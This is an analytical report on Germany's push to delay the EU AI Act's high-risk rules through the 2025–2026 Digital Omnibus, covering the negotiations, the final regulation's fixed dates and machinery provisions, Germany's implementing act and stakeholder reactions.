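On 10 November, Table.Media had reported that the draft omnibus contained no "stop the clock" for the AI Act. Germany's paper had been in Brussels for more than two weeks by then, so it had evidently not secured a delay by itself. By the time of the summit, a leaked draft postponed the Annex III rules until December 2027. However, the Commission had been considering a delay since September, and the earlier draft may have been incomplete.

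The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November. Its reasons were close to those Wildberger had given in Luxembourg. In the German text of the proposal, the Commission cited missing standards and guidance, and member states that had been slow to name their authorities and the bodies that assess products.

The Commission tied the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards and other support. The Annex III rules would apply six months after it formally confirmed that enough of this support was available, and the Annex I rules twelve months after. If it never confirmed this, both sets of rules would still start on fixed final dates. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* sets out those dates, which are in the last column of the table. The German column adds one year to the original dates.

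| | Original start | German request | Commission's latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission thus offered a delay up to four months longer than Germany had requested for Annex III, and at most as long for Annex I. But if the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, the maker of the ranking tool would have had to comply from 1 June 2027, two months earlier than under the German request. Confirmation after early June 2027 would not have changed the Annex III deadline, because the final date would have come first.

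This design fits the missing-standards argument better than Germany's fixed year, because the length of the delay depends on when the standards are ready. But companies would know in advance only the latest date the rules could start to apply, and might get no more than six months' notice of the actual date.

Some press reports misstated what the delay covered. heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* described it as a postponement of the high-risk rules for large language models. The delay applied to high-risk systems, not to the duties of general-purpose model developers, which had been in force since August 2025. If the ranking tool runs on a language model, only the tool's provider, not the model's developer, gets more time. The Commission separately proposed delaying certain duties to mark AI-generated content, which affect chatbots and image generators, until 2 February 2027.

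### First reactions

German business welcomed the extra time but was less happy with how the Commission had arranged it. On the day of the proposal, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2025) praised both the postponement and its link to technical standards. By March 2026, the KI Bundesverband (2026) had concluded that companies could not plan around a decision whose timing was up to the Commission. It wanted the two final dates written into the law as firm limits, and an automatic shift if the standards were still missing. In December 2025, the digital industry association BVDW had also wanted dates companies could plan with, and Kuberzig (2025), in *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus*, found that the proposal created new legal uncertainty.

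Germany's largest industry federation, the BDI, had wanted considerably more than the one-year delay Wildberger requested. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, written before the proposal, it asked for at least 24 extra months for both annexes and for the removal of Annex I from the Act.

The German trade union confederation (DGB), whose members include people that hiring and monitoring software would assess, supported the goal of simplification but thought the proposals unsuitable. In its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission*, the DGB complained that the proposals would leave legal uncertainties unresolved indefinitely. The final dates limit the delay but do not make the requirements clearer.

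Some members of the European Parliament opposed the proposal before it was official. Armangau and Genovese reported that members from groups including The Left and the liberal Renew had signalled they would vote against it. Others, speaking anonymously, feared that it would open a "Pandora's box", expose consumers to more risk and mainly benefit large American technology companies. They also accused those companies of stalling on the current rules while spending more than ever on lobbying.

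Three large NGOs told Virkkunen in an open letter that the planned changes went "far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core parts of the GDPR, the e-privacy rules and the AI Act. In another open letter that November, Digitale Gesellschaft (2025), a German digital rights group, warned that penalties for selling dangerous AI systems would at the very least be delayed. Lena Rohrbach of Amnesty International (2025) called the omnibus a wolf in sheep's clothing. In the same press release, Felix Duffy of LobbyControl, the group that had criticised Wildberger's role in the Economic Council, urged the German government and the EU to resist pressure from the technology companies.

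For the AI Act, the charge of deregulation fits Germany's October paper better than it fits the new dates, because deleting Article 27, as the paper proposed, would have removed a duty instead of postponing it. The Commission's proposal also went beyond changing dates, since it relieved companies of their obligation to make sure their staff understand AI.

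## The negotiations, the law of July 2026 and what followed

### Agreement on the dates

On 19 December 2025, a month after the Commission published its proposal, the Bundesrat passed a resolution calling for a review of the EU's AI rules. The resolution did not bind the government, and Wildberger's ministry took four months to answer it. By then, the main dispute in Brussels was no longer about dates.

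*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported that Parliament and Council both adopted positions in March 2026 that would postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. These were the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. Germany could therefore expect at least the one-year delay it had asked for, if the two institutions agreed on the rest of the law in time.

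Parliament and the Council still disagreed about AI in products. Parliament wanted to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's product laws, which could have taken AI in medical devices, toys and connected cars out of the Act. Germany sits in the Council, but its minister, Wildberger, was closer to Parliament on this point.

### From more time to relief for industry

The October paper had already combined a delay with cuts, but for industrial products it mainly asked for consistent definitions. By April 2026, Wildberger was making industry his priority.

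Wildberger's speech to the Bundestag on 20 March was still fairly general. In *Rede zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026), he said the government was pressing for improvements to the AI Act in Brussels. He described a founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20 percent more efficient and whose first customer was American, because the legal framework in the United States was faster. The story is weak evidence against the high-risk rules, because they did not yet apply to anyone and software that only makes a factory more efficient might not be high-risk anyway.

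A month later, in a speech at the Hannover Messe industrial fair, he said the Council's position "does not go far enough" (*Rede auf der Hannover Messe*, 2026). He wanted no double requirements for high-risk AI systems, especially in industries that the EU already regulated.

The German government replied to the Bundesrat on 21 April. It wrote that it had consistently urged the EU institutions to be more ambitious. It stressed that German manufacturers developing AI for their own sectors needed a coherent legal framework, and argued that using each sector's existing procedures would also prevent bottlenecks at the notified bodies.

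The reply also listed aims that had little to do with industry. The government wanted some uses removed from Annex III and national authorities, rather than the Commission's AI Office, to supervise AI used by security agencies. It also asked the Commission to clarify that simple statistical models, such as linear regression, fall outside the Act. A bank that estimates credit risk with a basic formula would then not have to treat the formula as AI.

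The case for industrial relief would hold even if the standards had been on time. A lift manufacturer, for example, already has to show that its product is safe. If the AI Act makes it document the same risk again in a different format, that adds cost without making anyone safer.

How often that would happen is less clear. Parliament and the Council wrote in the recitals of the final law that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complements the product laws without duplicating them. They also pointed out that the original Act already let manufacturers build its checks into their existing risk and quality management.

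Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that under a full exemption, a chatbot in a doll could tell a child to do something harmful and nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the EU had added AI rules to its toy safety law. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, accepted that overlapping rules were hard for companies to manage. But he warned that moving AI into the product laws could delay standards in those sectors and end up as deregulation.

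### The stalled talks and the deal of 7 May

Negotiators had expected to agree in late April but could not settle their differences over Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Travers Smith wrote in *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026) that the talks almost broke down.

The deadlock put the delay at risk. Without an amendment in force by 2 August, the Annex III duties would have begun on their original date, although both institutions wanted to postpone them. Anyone who held out for more relief for manufacturers therefore risked losing the extra time companies had been promised.

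The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Wildberger spoke in the Bundestag that day about his ministry's first year. In *Rede in der Aktuellen Stunde zur Zwischenbilanz des neuen Bundesministeriums* (2026), he said Germany needed its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem for AI, but mentioned neither the AI Act nor the deal.

Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Parliament press release). The Council approved it on 29 June (law firm Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

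### Fixed dates

Under the adopted text, in German the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. This delays them by sixteen months for Annex III, four more than Germany had requested, and by one year for Annex I, as Germany had requested.

The Commission had wanted the rules to start earlier if standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and Council dropped that condition. They gave no specific reason in the recitals, but wrote that they wanted to ensure legal certainty and prevent further delays. Fixed dates solve the planning problem that German business associations had complained about.

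The fixed dates also have a drawback. Under the Commission's proposal, the Annex III rules could have applied sooner if standards were ready early. Now job applicants have to wait until December 2027 for the rules to protect them, even if companies are ready before then.

If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the rules will start anyway, and the maker of the ranking tool will face the uncertainty that the delay was supposed to remove. The KI Bundesverband had asked for an automatic extension in that case, but Parliament and Council only told the Commission to make sure that support arrives in time.

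### What Germany won and lost on industrial AI

Germany's clearest gain was for machinery. The new law moves the Machinery Regulation to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028, and Parliament and Council insisted on an equivalent level of protection. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled press, for example, will still have to meet AI requirements but will find them in one law instead of two.

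The law partly addresses McNamara's concern about standards. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the relevant standards written for the AI Act.

The AI Act still applies to makers of other products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, but the Commission can limit individual duties where a product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027, a year before the Annex I rules begin, to decide which duties to limit. Travers Smith expected some technology and medical device companies to be disappointed that they had not won a full exemption.

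A narrower definition of "safety component" will help some of them. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, as long as its failure would not endanger people or property. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift could fall outside the high-risk rules, while software that stops the doors closing on someone would not.

Germany had also wanted existing certifiers to check the AI in products. The new law lets certifiers already approved under the product laws do so, on certain conditions, until January 2028, 18 months after it took effect. The Annex I duties begin about six months later, so this mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. After January 2028, certifiers need approval under the AI Act, although they can apply for both approvals together where the product law allows it.

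Measured against Wildberger's demand in Hanover, Germany got one set of rules for machines and a promise to remove duplication elsewhere. Results on its other aims were mixed. All small and medium-sized companies can now use the simplified quality management that the original Act reserved for microenterprises, as Germany had asked in October. National authorities keep their role in areas such as law enforcement and border control. But the recitals, which explain the law's changes in detail, include nothing about cutting the uses in Annex III or removing the fundamental rights impact assessment.

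### Systems sold before the new dates

The most serious criticism of the delay is that some systems may never have to comply, because the cut-off for exempting products already on the market moved with the start date. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" in an interview with Soares. He warned that companies now had a reason to bring their riskiest systems to market early, because those carry the most obligations.

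If the maker of the ranking tool sells its first licence on 1 November 2027, it can still sell the same version to hundreds of private employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. A competitor that first sells an equivalent tool on 3 December 2027 must meet every requirement. Parliament and Council confirmed in the recitals that once a company has lawfully sold a single unit, it may keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged.

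Even without the delay, the exemption would have covered hiring tools first sold before 2 August 2026. The postponement adds only those that reach the market in the following sixteen months. Germany's own proposal would have added those from the first twelve. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law also apply to all these tools, although an applicant who does not know why the software ranked her low will struggle to use either.

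A stronger reply is that software rarely stays the same for long, and a tool may lose its exemption if the company retrains it on new data and the scoring changes substantially. But this also gives the company a reason not to change an exempt tool, even if it discovers that the tool treats some applicants unfairly.

Parliament and Council could have avoided most of this by postponing the duties but leaving the cut-off at August 2026. Companies would still have had until December 2027 to prepare, and tools first sold between those dates would then have had to comply. Companies that launched products before the standards were ready might have had to redesign them later. But this approach would have fitted the missing-standards argument better, since that argument supports extra time to comply, not a permanent exemption.

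### The German implementing act

In May 2025, Wildberger had promised a national law "as soon as possible". The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and Germany missed that deadline by almost a year. Its implementing act and the EU's delay eventually moved through their parliaments side by side:

| 2026 | EU amendment | German implementing act |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Wildberger presents the bill |
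| March | Parliament and Council adopt their positions | The Bundestag holds its first debate |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | |
| 11 June | | The Bundestag passes the act |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the law | |
| 29 June | The Council approves the law | |
| 10 July | | The Bundesrat lets the act pass |
| 24 July | The EU publishes the law | |
| 28 July | | Germany publishes the act |

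Wildberger did not want a new "super-authority" for AI and spread supervision across existing authorities. Germany's implementing act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), gives responsibility to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms and energy, unless the act names another authority. The authorities that already inspect toys or lifts also supervise the AI in them, and the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated financial business. Each German state decides who supervises AI used by its own public bodies.

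The ranking tool can therefore have two supervisors. The Federal Network Agency supervises its use by a private employer, and an authority chosen by the state supervises its use by a city council. A new centre at the agency is supposed to make sure that both authorities interpret the AI Act the same way.

Researchers and industry warned in February that this model could cause friction and inconsistent enforcement, according to Table.Media's *AI oversight in Germany* (2026). In March, the Bundesrat asked for changes to the clause that assigns supervision (Bundesregierung, 2026). In his speech of 20 March, Wildberger replied to calls for more centralisation by saying that companies would keep the contacts they already knew and that the constitution limited how much the federal government could centralise.

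The governing CDU/CSU and SPD backed the bill in committee. The far-right AfD and the Greens voted against it and The Left abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Six days before the European Parliament voted on the EU deal, the committee adapted the bill to it by mentioning machinery separately. The Bundestag passed the bill the next day, and in July the Bundesrat chose not to send it to mediation.

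Bitkom welcomed the act in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), because companies would finally know who was responsible for what.

It makes sense to set up enforcement before the high-risk duties begin, because other rules have to be enforced sooner. The bans already apply, and Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* that further rules, including rules on labelling AI-generated images, would take effect in early August. Wildberger also argued that certification could only start on time if Germany had named the authorities involved. A company that has until December 2027 to comply can now ask its future supervisor what it expects.

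The delay leaves people affected by AI with fewer enforceable rules. An applicant who suspects that the ranking tool treated her unfairly can complain to a new central office at the Federal Network Agency. But until December 2027, the agency cannot require the tool's maker to meet the high-risk rules, and may never be able to if the company sold the tool before then.

Germany asked for more time on companies' behalf, but its own slowness also weakens its case for the delay. The rules were postponed partly because national authorities were late, so the German government was partly responsible for the companies' uncertainty.

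The government must review the new structure within 18 months of the act taking effect, which means by about the start of 2028. The Annex III duties will have applied for only weeks by then, so the review can hardly show how well the authorities enforce them. A second review after three years should be more informative.

A dispute over responsibilities has already begun. North Rhine-Westphalia plans to become the first state with its own AI sandbox, a programme in which companies develop AI under official supervision. In *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, Botta (2026) supports the idea but criticises the draft for separating supervision inside the sandbox from later market surveillance. A company could follow one authority's advice and then have to convince another. Botta fears that the sandbox would produce more legal uncertainty than innovation.

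### Too little change or too much

Some critics thought the EU had wasted the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself more time. Raposo regards the Act as overregulation that demands too much of high-risk systems.

She is largely right about the ranking tool. Its maker gets sixteen more months and perhaps some simpler paperwork, but the core duties on data, risk management and human oversight remain. Her description fits machinery less well, because the new law changes where manufacturers find their obligations and how they show they have met them. Whether the EU should have kept the core duties is a separate question, and people who want protection from biased hiring software would say it was right to do so.

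Industry was also dissatisfied, although much of its criticism concerned the EU's whole simplification drive and not just AI. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarised Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. The interviewees found simplification too slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said simplification was "drowning in the inertia" of talks between officials.

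Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and LobbyControl saw the opposite problem. In an analysis that Soares cited, they found that 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with NGOs. They concluded that the omnibus laws came from corporate wish lists. These figures measure access rather than influence on the outcome. Business won the delay to the AI rules, but Parliament and Council also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people without their consent, and restored a duty, dropped in earlier drafts, to register certain systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

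### Wildberger since the deal

From June 2026, Wildberger talked more about the dangers of advanced AI. On 9 June, he announced a national AI safety institute modelled on the British one (dpa, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). In early September, after incidents involving AI agents, he said "the risks are real" and called for international oversight similar to that of nuclear power (*Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht*, 2026). Later that month, he demanded more safety from AI companies (*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen*, 2026).

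The Bundestag debated AI regulation on 25 September at the request of the Greens, and speakers from several parties thanked them for putting it on the agenda, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).

These statements sound different from Wildberger's advice in November 2025 to build products first and examine them afterwards. They do not necessarily contradict his support for the delay, because the high-risk rules mostly concern particular uses and products, while his September warnings were about AI that acts on its own. Someone can want international control of the most powerful systems and still think that the maker of a hiring tool needs more time. But if the risks of AI justify checks before harm occurs, they are also an argument for the checks before sale that the delay postponed.

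Wildberger also said that Europe could still catch up with the United States and China in AI, according to the dpa report *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich*.
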